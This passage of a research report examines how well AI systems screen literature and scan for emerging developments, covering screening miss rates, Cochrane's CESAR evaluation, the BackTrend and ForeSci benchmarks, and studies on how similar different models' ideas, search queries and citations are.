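AI screeners are usually compared with human screeners, and one person working alone is not very reliable. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* (Affengruber, Dobrescu and colleagues, 2022) cites a randomised trial in which single screeners missed an average of 13% of relevant studies, while pairs missed 3%. It also cites *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019), which found that the share missed by single screeners varied widely between reviews, from 0 to 58%, with a median of 5%. Cochrane prefers two screeners but accepts one for titles and abstracts if two aren't feasible, according to *Enhancing the quality of systematic reviews and meta-analyses*.

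| Screener | Relevant studies missed |
|---|---:|
| One person, randomised trial | 13% |
| Two people, same trial | 3% |
| One person, median of several tests | 5% |
| AI systems, two-year programme | 2–11% |
| ASReview, first 500 abstracts | 11% |
| GPT-5, top 15% of abstracts | 21% of main reports, 35% of supplementary reports |

The tests used different reviews and reference lists, so small differences between their results mean little. On these figures, the better AI systems perform somewhere between one human screener and two.

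The trial also suggests that two people tend to miss different studies. Single screeners missed 13.4% of relevant studies and pairs missed 2.5%, close to the 1.8% expected if two screeners' misses were independent. The interval for pairs runs from 1.2% to 4.9%, so their misses may overlap more than chance would predict, but a second person clearly caught most of what the first missed. The corresponding test for AI screeners would measure how many of the studies missed by one model a second model catches.

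Two people screening the same papers can still miss the same studies. Affengruber and colleagues describe a review in which paired screeners wrongly excluded 11 of 134 eligible publications because the titles and abstracts were uninformative, which also led the models to miss studies. The review team recovered all 11 by checking the reference lists of the included studies. This works for established research, but a new preprint won't be in other papers' reference lists yet.

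People and models don't always miss the same papers. In the time-pressure review, both human screeners overlooked a paper about time pressure and improvisation in a software team, but both models accepted it.

### What should a miss cost?

Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, argue that most tests of AI screening use measures that hide misses. A false alarm costs a reviewer a few minutes, but a missed study may be lost for good. They reanalysed an earlier test of 18 models on medical reviews, including one with about 4,500 papers, of which 172 were relevant:

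| Model | Relevant papers missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if a miss counts as 10 false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 7B | 172 | 0 | 96.2% | 1,720 |
| Llama 3 Athene 70B | 125 | 82 | 95.4% | 1,332 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 281 | 91.8% | 1,181 |

Gemma had the best accuracy because it rejected every paper. Llama 3.1 8B had the worst accuracy and the lowest cost. It found 35 more relevant papers than the larger Llama model but raised 199 more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile if missing a relevant paper is worse than raising about six false alarms.

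Madeyski and colleagues also want a measure that gives no credit for guessing. They start from the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between the model's decisions and the correct ones. It is 1 for a perfect screener and about 0 for one that guesses. Both Llama models score 0.29. The weighted version counts each relevant paper w times:

WMCC = w(TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(w·TP + FP) · w(TP + FN) · (TN + FP) · (TN + w·FN)]

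TP is the number of relevant papers found, FN is the number of relevant papers missed, FP is the number of irrelevant papers accepted, and TN is the number of irrelevant papers rejected. When w is 10, the smaller Llama model scores 0.48 and the larger one scores 0.40.

The choice of measure can determine which model a team chooses. When Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed the data from Huotala and colleagues, the best model by the weighted coefficient differed from the best by the unweighted one in 55% of the reviews they could evaluate. In one review of 9,695 papers, the model with the best accuracy missed 63.3% of the relevant papers, the one with the best unweighted coefficient missed 43.9%, and the one with the best weighted coefficient missed only 5.8%. Yet none of the five papers in their survey that claimed to measure savings in work had assigned a penalty to missed papers.

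The weight of 10 is a judgement, and another study in the survey used 30. The weighted coefficient can also be higher for a setting that misses more relevant papers. In a test of ChatGPT-4, it was higher for a setting that missed 16 than for one that missed 14, because the stricter setting cut false alarms from 35 to 17. The extra misses may not have mattered much. Only two of the 16 still counted as lost evidence after full-text screening, probably because reviewers would have dropped most of the others after reading them.

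The coefficient also judges each screener separately, so it can't give extra weight to papers that every agency misses.

### Cochrane's platform study

Review teams have adopted automation faster than they have tested it. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, cite a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments and guidelines. The survey found that 89% had used an automation tool, but the biggest barrier was not knowing how well a particular tool performed. In their Cochrane study, CESAR, they aim to measure this during real review work.

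*Cochrane evaluation of (semi-)automated review methods* (CESAR; Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) compares AI tools that assist people, and AI tools that work alone, with two trained people working independently as teams update Cochrane reviews. Its design comes from drug trials that compare several treatments with one control group and can add or drop treatments along the way. Cochrane chose Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 submissions, with five more tools in reserve, and says that their selection is not an endorsement.

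*Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, a set of slides by Gartlehner, describes 10 to 15 review updates and the rules for dropping a screening tool. Cochrane will drop a tool if its sensitivity is below 80%, or if the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is below 95%. A tool that finds 18 of 20 relevant studies has a sensitivity of 90%, with an interval of roughly 70% to 97%, so Cochrane would keep it. A tool that finds 180 of 200 has the same sensitivity, but Cochrane would drop it because the larger sample narrows the interval to about 85% to 93%, which rules out a sensitivity of 95%.

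These thresholds are based on what reviewers expect, because there is no agreed standard. In a survey of people in the field, about three-quarters expected a tool to find more than 80% of relevant studies, and a quarter expected more than 95%. The lower threshold is below the 87% that single human screeners found in the randomised trial. At the full-text stage, a tool must also correctly reject at least half of the irrelevant papers, a requirement that the systems in the two-year programme would not have met.

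CESAR will also repeat fully automated tasks ten times in one day to see whether the answers change, and trace how errors affect each review's findings. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner describes CESAR as the first study that aims to measure that effect. The study has one institutional conflict of interest, because RTI International, with which Gartlehner is affiliated, bought a stake in Nested Knowledge in 2024. He declares no personal ties to either company.

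Cochrane expected results in the latter part of 2026, but none had appeared by early December. The results should give a much better estimate of how many studies each tool misses and whether those studies matter. They may be less useful for learning whether Laser AI and Nested Knowledge miss the same studies. The study assigns the tools at random, and if each review update receives only one, the two tools' omissions can't be compared on the same update.

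## Can agents notice a development before it is widely known?

Horizon scanning, unlike screening, has no existing set of correct answers to test against. When the goat preprint appears, nobody knows whether it describes the start of an epidemic or a local oddity, and finding out may take years. Researchers therefore mostly test scanning on past developments. They withhold recent papers and check whether a model can name the developments that followed. In a 2026 test of this kind, the best of seven systems found less than a fifth of the early signals.

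### Why the answer key comes late

Few of the topics a scanner could flag go on to grow rapidly. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, counted a medical topic as a success if its yearly number of records in PubMed, a database of medical papers, tripled within three years and reached 100. About one in 70 tracked topics met this standard, while about one in 11 shrank by 30% or more. A scanner's hits are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many hits random selection would have produced.

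Testing on past data avoids waiting for outcomes, but information from after the test date can leak in. Gracia found this problem in his own work. He had validated a revision of his detection software with publication counts through 2025, so the test on 2021 topics included data showing the later decline in COVID-19 research. Without the later data, the revision did far worse.

The names used in a test can also reveal what happened later. In July 2011, all eight PubMed records on the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir used its code name, PSI-7977. A test that asked about "sofosbuvir" as of 2011 would reveal that the drug continued in development.

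The stricter method is to make predictions now and check them later. Gracia has sealed six lists of twenty medical topics with digital fingerprints, which will reveal any later change. He will judge five lists in early 2029 and the sixth in early 2030. His detector uses no language model. Because its workings are secret and he has a financial interest in the company that sells its lists, the sealed lists should be more convincing evidence than his results on past data.

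### How BackTrend works

In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested language models directly on weak signals. They took 25 AI research topics, including large language models and explainable AI, from a 2024 European Commission report and traced each one back to its early signs.

Zhou and colleagues collected about 278,000 papers from 2019 to 2024. A GPT model extracted up to two candidate signals, each a research problem or a method, from every abstract published before 2024. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers kept candidates that were rare at first, grew until 2023, and made up a share of papers in 2024 at least 1.2 times their earlier peak. Of about 133,000 candidates, 125 passed. Two AI researchers checked these and kept 66, covering 18 of the 25 topics.

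One of the 66 is the retrieval-augmented language model, which looks up documents before answering. Its share of papers on large language models rose from 3% of its 2023 level in 2019 to 45% in 2022, and in 2024 it was nearly three times the 2023 level. Fields often rename ideas as they mature, so Zhou and colleagues counted a 2024 paper if it cited the idea's early papers, whatever words it used. But a paper can cite an idea without being about it, so part of the measured rise may come from the change in counting.

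Each system was then given the name of a topic and asked to list at least ten early problems or methods behind it, starting with its most confident guess. It was supposed to use only evidence from before 2024. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, decided which guesses matched the known signals, not counting ideas that were merely related. Two people marked the same guesses and ranked the systems in broadly the same order.

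This is easier than real scanning in one respect, because the system can search for a topic already known to have become important. Someone scanning in 2019 would not have known to look for the forerunners of large language models. The signals also had to keep growing until 2023, so some were no longer faint by the cutoff.

### How much the systems recovered

The main score, F1, combines precision and recall:

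F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. If a list has two known signals and a system finds both in ten guesses, its recall is 100% and its precision is 20%, so its F1 is only 33%. The lists in BackTrend held about two signals on average, so even an excellent scanner that made ten guesses would usually have a low F1. For an agency that can tolerate false alarms, the share of signals found in the first ten guesses is a more useful measure.

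| System | How it worked | F1 | Signals recovered in ten guesses |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Model alone | 10.1% | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Model alone | 5.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Model alone | 5.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Given 50 papers | 6.6% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Given 50 papers | 4.4% | 12.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch 30B | Agent | 5.6% | 10.4% |
| DR-Tulu 8B | Agent | 6.0% | 14.4% |

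The best system, DeepSeek-R1, had no search tools. Both agents ran on fairly small models, so their results are weak evidence about agents built on the strongest ones. Newer models have since overtaken all seven systems.

DeepSeek-R1 may also have drawn on evidence from after 2023. For the systems that searched, software removed papers published after that year. The three models working alone were only told to ignore later evidence, although their training text runs past 2023. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat these three models' scores as optimistic.

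More searching helped the Tongyi agent only up to a point. It recovered 6.6% of signals with no searches, 16.6% with three rounds and 18.2% with eight, but only 10.4% when it could search without limit, possibly because useful papers are harder to pick out among the many related ones a long search returns. The experiment did not test this explanation. The drop is also less dramatic than it looks, because the scores are averages over 30 lists and finding every signal on two or three more lists would make up the difference.

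### Near misses

Zhou and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's mistakes into four types:

| Error | Topic | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Topic drift | Trustworthy AI | The signals concerned how far people trust and rely on AI. The leading guesses concerned how well models cope with unfamiliar data. |
| Granularity mismatch | Attention in image-recognition networks | Most of the signals were whole families of network design. The leading guesses were small components. |
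| Lexical near-miss | Masked language models | The signals included masked video modelling. GPT-5.4 guessed "multimodal masking objectives", which shares some of the words but is a different idea. |
| Coverage failure | Large language models | GPT-5.4 found two of five problems and missed others, including the detection of machine-written text. |

In the last case, the two correct guesses ranked tenth and eleventh, behind nine broader worries about reliability and evaluation, so an official who read only the first five would have missed both.

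Some of these mistakes may be early signals missing from the answer key. Two annotators reviewed 100 unmatched guesses without seeing the key, and one found 57% plausible as early signals while the other found 49%. So F1 probably understates the systems' precision, although being plausible is a much easier standard to meet than having grown later. The finding doesn't change recall of the 66 known signals, most of which every system missed.

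The systems also offered guesses for every topic, including the seven of 25 for which no signal passed all the checks. Their lists for those seven topics averaged about six guesses each. An agency that asks such a system for weak signals every morning will therefore get some even on days when there are none.

### What all seven missed

Zhou and colleagues do not report how often the systems found the same signals, but the recovery rates limit how many signals all seven systems could have missed. The following percentages are this report's own calculations from those rates.

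- If no two systems found the same signal, their rates add up to 88.6%, and all seven missed about 11%.
- If the other six found only signals that DeepSeek-R1 also found, all seven missed about 82%.
- If the systems' misses were independent, all seven missed about 39%, which is the product of their miss rates.

These percentages are averaged across lists, so a list with one signal counts as much as a list with six. For methods alone, the lower limit rises to about 20%.

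The range is too wide to settle whether the systems share a blind spot. At the 82% end, an agency using DeepSeek-R1 would gain nothing by adding the other six systems. Pooling all seven would recover nearly five times as many signals as DeepSeek-R1 alone at the 11% end, but the agency would have to read up to 70 guesses per list.

The true rate of joint misses is probably above 39%, because some lists were harder than others. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 41.8% on its best list and matched nothing on the list of problems in trustworthy AI. If the other systems struggled with the same lists, they would all miss the same items more often than if their misses were independent, for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave.

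Repeated guesses are another hint, though a weak one. The seven systems produced 210 lists for the scored topics. If these were about as long as the lists for the seven empty topics, they held nearly 1,300 guesses, few of which matched. After Zhou and colleagues removed duplicates, 589 unmatched guesses remained, so about half may have been repeats. Some could come from one system repeating itself across similar topics, since four of the 18 are varieties of federated learning, in which many devices train a model without pooling their data. But if different systems kept making the same guesses, their seven lists for a topic covered fewer possibilities than the number of lists suggests.

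### When someone else supplies the options

Noticing a development is different from choosing among developments that somebody has already named. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested choosing, with 500 tasks in four fields of AI research. Some tasks involved predicting which of several given research directions would gain momentum over the next three or six months. Others involved identifying the problem holding a field back, ranking possible projects, or choosing a suitable place to publish.

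The evidence for most tasks stopped at the end of September or December 2025. Tian and colleagues used versions of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-235B whose training data reportedly ended before 30 September 2025. They also checked 5,000 answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 for names that could only have come from later papers, and confirmed no leaks. The test is stricter than BackTrend in this respect.

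Each model made forecasts alone, with retrieved papers, and inside three kinds of research agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement with what happened later averaged about 0.62 for the models alone and 0.64 for the agents. Estimated persuasiveness rose more, from about 0.60 to 0.65. These estimates came from a statistical model fitted to human ratings of 1,200 answers. An official could therefore trust an agent's forecast more than its small gain in accuracy justifies.

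One agent ranked a gap in testing embodied AI (AI that acts through a body, such as a robot's) last among a set of priorities because the tools were immature, but the answer key ranked it first. The agent's answer scored 0.89 for its use of evidence and only 0.20 for agreement with later developments. This mistake is easy to make with weak signals because nearly everything looks immature at that stage.

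In both tests, systems often found relevant material but still gave the wrong answer. Tian and colleagues had agents check their reasoning before deciding, for instance by asking whether the evidence matched the forecast's time span. This raised agreement with later developments slightly, by 0.028.

Neither test closely resembles the goat disease case. AI research produces thousands of papers that are easy to search, whereas an outbreak may begin with one preprint in Portuguese. ForeSci also looks only months ahead.

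Older software that counts papers is another possible source of early warnings. In Gracia's study, burst detection, which looks for sudden rises in how often a topic appears, made 120 selections over six years. Of these, 45 were topics that later tripled and ten were topics that shrank. Random choice would have selected about two that tripled and ten that shrank. BackTrend left out such methods because they produce general trends rather than a list of forerunners for a given topic, and Gracia tested no language models, so there is no direct comparison. Counting software might well miss different things from a language model, but it can't detect a burst from a single preprint.

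### The record of human scanners

Nobody gave the BackTrend tasks to people, so the evidence on human scanning comes from other kinds of test. The best-known is *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019), which used scientific papers and news coverage to review each topic on the 2009 conservation list. Eleven of the 15 topics, including microplastics, synthetic meat and environmental uses of mobile sensors, had at least moderate effects ten years later.

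This result and the AI results measure different things, although this one looks far better. The panel chose broad issues, which then had ten years to develop, and the review had no random comparison. Eight of the review's nine authors had also helped write the original list, *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*.

The review also followed only topics the panel had listed, so it measured something like precision. An important issue that nobody on the panel had thought of could not lower the score. Later panels left a partial record of the issues they passed over. For *A 2021 Horizon Scan of Emerging Global Biological Conservation Issues*, 25 people submitted 97 topics and chose 15. Following the other 82 for a decade would provide a comparison group and reveal some misses, though not the issues that nobody submitted.

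A warning can look like a mistake if it helps prevent what it warned about. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) describes how the conservation scanners reviewed the issues they had identified for 2016. AI had arrived faster than expected. International agreements had partly averted unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, so a strict scorer might count that warning as a false alarm. The scanners say they aim to improve preparedness rather than to predict accurately.

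Few organisations check their old lists. Gracia surveyed public sources in September 2026 and found no commercial provider or public programme that had published an assessment of its own old lists. He seems to have overlooked at least one attempt. In *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012) set out to measure how accurately England's National Horizon Scanning Centre had identified new drugs. They checked against the databases of the centre's users and international collaborators, so a drug that all of them had overlooked would not count as a miss, as with pooling in search tests.

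Research funding offers a rougher test, since a grant is a kind of bet on a topic. For each of eight funders, Gracia took the topics named in the most grants each year, up to twenty. Between 21% and 36% of these took off, compared with 22% for a random choice from the same candidates. The funders' full sets of grants covered far more of the topics that took off. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded 56 of 63 such topics before Gracia's detector first listed them, and eventually funded all 63.

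So spreading money widely caught nearly everything, while the funders' favourites did little better than chance. But all 63 topics came from the detector, so the count leaves out anything that both it and the funders missed. Gracia matched grants to topics by name alone and calls this part of the study exploratory.

### Do human scanners share blind spots?

Human scanners share sources, and some read one another's work. According to *"Ready for the future?"*, England's medicines centre used journals, the output of other scanning organisations, meetings with drug companies, and a database set up jointly by the health department and the industry's trade association. Reading other scanners' work can't reveal developments they all missed. Companies are also a limited source of information about surprising developments, since they mostly report products they hope to sell.

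Small budgets encourage this sharing. *Use of the Internet in Scanning the Horizon*, an early survey that probably reached most health scanning agencies in the industrialised world, found that teams had 1.5 to 7 full-time staff and that about half of the agencies actively used the internet to find new technologies. *Opportunities and Challenges in Cross-Country Collaboration* cites a 2022 report that found systematic scanning for medicines in only six countries in WHO's European region, and recommends that countries work together to save resources. A joint system would help countries that have no scanning of their own, but, like EIOS, it could leave all its members with the same gaps.

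The conservation panels also have some continuity in membership. Seven of the 25 people who wrote the 2021 scan had worked on the first one, more than a decade earlier. The other 18 had not, so the panel's outlook could have changed a good deal.

Human teams are likely to share blind spots because they share sources and colleagues, but none of these studies counted the developments that several human teams missed together. Without a human figure to compare with the 11% to 82% for the seven systems in BackTrend, we cannot yet tell whether replacing human scanners with agents would make joint misses more common.

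## Do different agents search for and cite the same things?

Tests of relevance judgement and screening give each model the documents, but a scanning agent has to find its own by deciding what to ask about, which words to search for and which sources to open. If the agents at ten agencies all fail to retrieve the goat preprint, a second model or a human reviewer is unlikely to recover it, and each agency's recall on the documents it retrieved can still look perfect.

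Agents from different companies are most alike in the ideas they start with and in the papers they pick from a given list. They differ much more in the web pages they retrieve, though different pages can still omit the same event.

### Ideas about where to look

An agent looking for early signs of outbreaks has to think of data to check, such as school absences or drug sales. The closest evidence on how much such ideas vary comes from creative tasks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot use and collected 50 answers per model to each request. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar any two answers were, with 1 for the closest match.

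When a model answered the same request 50 times, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, for example, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. Ten agencies using the same model will therefore tend to get the same suggestions, and switching supplier may not help.

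Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these scores exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them only with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was 0.1 to 0.2. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to the same request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. That is near the bottom of the range for answers from different models, so part of the apparent agreement comes from answering the same question. Individual models still repeat themselves somewhat, since answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as answers with different ideas did.

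Both teams studied answers to a request for a metaphor about time, where the agreement doesn't depend on similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues used a model to label the answers and found a river in 90% of 2,150 answers from 43 open models and in 81% of 750 answers from 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team has a usable set of human answers for comparison.

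The newer models also produced 36 other metaphors, and most of the rare ones appeared only when a model offered several metaphors instead of one. Asking an agent for thirty places to look may therefore turn up ideas that it would leave out if asked only for the best one.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, do have a human comparison. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. Their scores measure distance, so higher numbers mean more varied answers:

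| Task | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---:|---:|
| List creative uses for an everyday object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Write a chain of associated words | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| List ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

In *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that individual models' answers were about as original as people's, so an agency looking at one model's output would not notice that other models give similar answers. Changing supplier made little difference: in a version of the test with more objects, the average distance was 0.445 between unrelated models and 0.441 between five models from Meta's Llama family. Part of the gap between models and people may come from the format of their answers, because it narrowed to 0.71 for models against 0.85 for people when Wenger and Kenett compared only one-word uses for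 the objects.

Newer models may be more alike than older ones. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026), the average distance between different companies' models on the object test fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over three years of releases. On everyday open-ended requests, the decline was about an eighth as steep.

People who take ideas from a model can also produce more similar work. Wenger and Kenett describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who used GPT-4 produced more creative stories than writers working alone, but the stories were more similar to one another. Ten officials who each brainstorm with a chatbot could each write a better list but produce fewer distinct ideas as a group.

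In the opinion article *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, which reviews this research, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue that models reproduce the dominant patterns in their training text, especially those of wealthy English-speaking populations. They cite work in which texts revealed less about their writers' age, politics and personality after a model had polished them. They accept that some standardisation makes communication easier. In scanning, though, the same polishing could remove the unusual local wording that makes a field report stand out.

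### From ideas to search terms

In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) recorded the queries that three open agents wrote for questions from public collections. Queries for the same open-ended research question overlapped by 83%, compared with 35% for multi-part questions. The agents also tended to resubmit earlier queries, which the researchers interpret as reusing old wording after a failed attempt. Such an agent may therefore run many queries without searching much more broadly. The agents ran on models far smaller than today's commercial ones.

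Commercial agents search in more varied ways. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Claude sent one query at a time and could use each result to write the next, while the other three sent several at once. In a separate test that gave two models the same 1,000 requests, GPT-5.3 searched the web for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. An agent that answers from memory can't find a preprint posted this morning, although a scanning agent would normally be told to search.

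In the donated conversations, later queries became more specific, adding dates, places and names. This suits issue-centred scanning but could hinder exploratory scanning. An agent that starts with "unexplained illness in South America" may soon search for dengue in São Paulo, because dengue has a name and plenty of coverage.

Human searchers also differ from one another. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (2026) describes research in which people looking for the same information wrote queries that retrieved substantially different documents. Models can also write diverse queries, and these retrieved many of the same documents as the human queries. An agent that writes one set of queries in place of five people could still miss documents that only one of those people would have found.

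### References from memory

A model that suggests references without searching can offer only papers it learned about in training, and widely cited papers appear in training text far more often than obscure ones. *How deep do large language models internalize scientific literature and citation practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2026) found that the reference lists models generate stay on topic but favour prominent, recent and prestigious work, according to a later paper by Alemohammad and colleagues.

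In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) also found popularity bias, a tendency to select items that are already widely seen or cited. They hid citations in 1,746 papers on language technology and had six models write replacements. The models cited popular papers and older papers more often than the human authors had. The preference for older papers seems to conflict with the earlier finding about recent work, though the two studies may have measured age against different baselines. The popularity bias was stronger where the human authors were contrasting their work with someone else's, a context in which they more often cited recent, niche papers.

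The models' one advantage was that they cited authors further from the writer in a network of co-authors, whereas people often cite within their own social circle. An agent could therefore point an agency's staff to researchers they have never met, although those researchers would tend to be well known.

Amani and colleagues found that about 95% or more of the web pages the four products cited came from their search results. The few that came from memory tended to be on more popular sites.

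### Choosing from the same list

Agents given the same papers to choose from may pick the same ones. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 120 papers on one machine-learning technique. They showed 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic random sets of 30 and told them to cite at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the researchers invented the authors, reassigned the years and hid the citation counts.

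The models tended to cite the same papers. The twelve most-cited papers received 23–30% of each model's citations, compared with the 16% expected from random choice. The correlation between two models' preferences was about 0.8 when they came from the same company and 0.63 to 0.70 when they came from different companies, so using another company's model again added little variety.

Of the papers shown to the 11 models, 19% were not cited by any of them. If each model had independently cited a third of the papers, about 1% (0.67¹¹) would have gone uncited, compared with 67% if they had all made identical choices. The task had no correct answers, so these omissions aren't necessarily mistakes, but they show how models with similar preferences can leave the same papers unread.

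The models favoured papers about core methods and theory over applied work. When other models reworded the abstracts, GPT-5 mini's choices hardly changed, so it was responding to the abstracts' content. If scanning agents had the same preference, they might pass over a field report about sick goats in favour of a paper on a new method for modelling epidemics.

Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that mixing models is a limited remedy. Drawing citations equally from all 11 removed only 28% of the excess concentration. But people scanning the literature can pool the models' citations instead of averaging them. A single model cited about a third of the papers shown, while the 11 together cited 81%. Pooling therefore finds many more papers, but it means reading about 24 from each set of 30 instead of ten. A looser limit on citations may also help. In pilot runs without a limit, the models cited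 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no clear favourites.

The human comparison in this study is weaker. Eight experts did part of the same task, and their combined choices looked almost random. One expert completed 41 of the 53 sets, so this can't simply be different experts' tastes cancelling out. That expert may have had no firm preferences among these papers. Excluding their choices didn't change the overall result, but it left very little data.

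The agreement between models may also be weaker for new papers. In a later stage, eight models chose among real papers and papers that models had written. The correlation between the models' choices was 0.68 for the real papers and 0.20 for the model-written ones, which could not have been in any of the models' training data. A new preprint would also be absent from that data, but it is otherwise more like the real papers.

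### What live search returns

Search products add their own differences. Each one connects a model to a search engine, which decides which pages the model can read. Amani and colleagues measured how the four products used these engines in real conversations:

| Product | Queries per request | Results per query | Share of results cited |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13% |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 20% |
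| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 2% |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 34% |

Reddit and YouTube were the most common sources in ChatGPT's and Grok's results but never appeared in Claude's. Only DeepSeek's results included Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. The tests of ideas did not find this kind of variety. If the first sign of an outbreak were a Reddit post, an agency using Claude would probably miss it, while one using ChatGPT might not.

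The search system can affect which sources are cited more than the model does. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared ordinary Google results, Google's AI Overviews (the generated answers above those results) and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On average, only 18% of the sources returned by either ordinary search or AI Overviews appeared in both lists. AI Overviews and Gemini had the least similar sources of the three pairs, although AI Overviews runs on a version of Gemini. The difference was much larger than between two runs of the same system.

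Deep research tools, which are agents that read many sources and write a report with references, also vary from run to run. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) tested three of these tools and found that about 70% of the references changed between two identical requests, even with the most consistent tool. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found repetition in open-ended answers. Ten agencies using the same deep research tool would not all cite the same papers, and a single agency could widen its search by running the request several times.

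Live search favours prominent sources in some comparisons but not in others. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), five AI search systems reached slightly more obscure sites than ordinary Google search did, with 81–86% of their sites among the million most popular, compared with 89% of Google's. But Amani and colleagues found that the sites agents cite are more popular, on average, than those in their search results, so an agent may retrieve an obscure page and leave it out of its answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an analysis of 366,000 citations from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google systems, which found that each provider had its own sources but all of them concentrated on a limited set.

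Low overlap between agents' sources protects less against shared blind spots than it appears to. Two agents could return entirely different pages about the same dengue outbreak and both miss another important event. To measure shared blind spots, researchers would need a list of important items and a record of which agents found each one, but these audits mostly compare lists of web addresses. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) warns that answer similarity and source similarity are separate measures, so one can't be used in place of the other.

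Different agents may cite more of the same sites on obscure topics. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) found little overlap between the sites that different AI systems cited, but for most systems the overlap with Gemini was 3 to 4 percentage points higher on niche queries. Fewer sites cover a niche subject, so the systems relied more on the same ones. Weak signals are often niche subjects, and the only page about one may be on a server that none of the systems search.

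More sources don't guarantee a balanced report. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found that deep research agents gave highly one-sided answers to contested questions, and that their citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

### When different agents share an index

Agents that search research papers often rely on a few large indexes, including PubMed and the more general Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. These indexes make literature agents cheap to build, but agents from different companies that use the same indexes can miss the same papers. The web audits don't measure this because they cover general search engines.

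A small gap in a shared index can outweigh a lot of variety among models. Suppose ten agencies' agents search the same index, and each independently misses 20% of the important papers in it. The chance that all ten miss a given important paper is about one in ten million. If the index itself lacks 5% of the important papers, each agent's miss rate rises only to 24%, but the chance that all ten miss a paper rises to about 5%, and better models would not reduce it below that.

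A second index would help more. If five of the agencies switched to an index that also lacked 5% of the papers, and the two sets of gaps were independent, the share of papers that all the agencies miss would fall to about 0.25%. Real gaps probably overlap more, because indexes often take records from the same publishers and registries. A paper that a veterinary laboratory posts only on its own website could be missing from every index.

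Some indexed papers are also hard to find. The record may have no abstract, or only an abstract in Portuguese. If the index ranks results partly by citations, a new preprint will start near the bottom. An agent that reads only the first fifty results will then favor highly cited papers, even if its model has no such bias.

Agents that share a catalogue can still make similar choices within it. In a shopping test from *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), 45% of the agents' selections were duplicates, compared with 23% of people's. Shopping differs greatly from epidemic surveillance, but there too the agents' preferences and the catalogue's limits could combine to produce duplicate selections.

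### Other languages, prompts and private data

The best argument for agents is that they can read sources that a human team can't. A team of five English speakers might never open a Portuguese preprint server, whereas an agent can search in Portuguese and translate what it finds. The language of the query strongly affects which sources turn up. In the Baidu and Google audit, the sites cited in Google's Chinese and English AI answers overlapped by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. An agency that runs the same search in six languages could reach many sources that its English search would miss. But the agency has to ask for the other languages, since an agent with English instructions may search only in English.

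Different prompts can also restore some variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their requests for metaphors, such as asking for an unexpected comparison. Under the most effective ones, the share of answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers the labelling model couldn't classify. The number of different ideas did not clearly rise. In Wenger and Kenett's test with everyday objects, a prompt demanding bold, original answers raised the average distance between models from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the 0.74 between people. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that prompting made individual ideas more novel, but the models' ideas as a group stayed similar.

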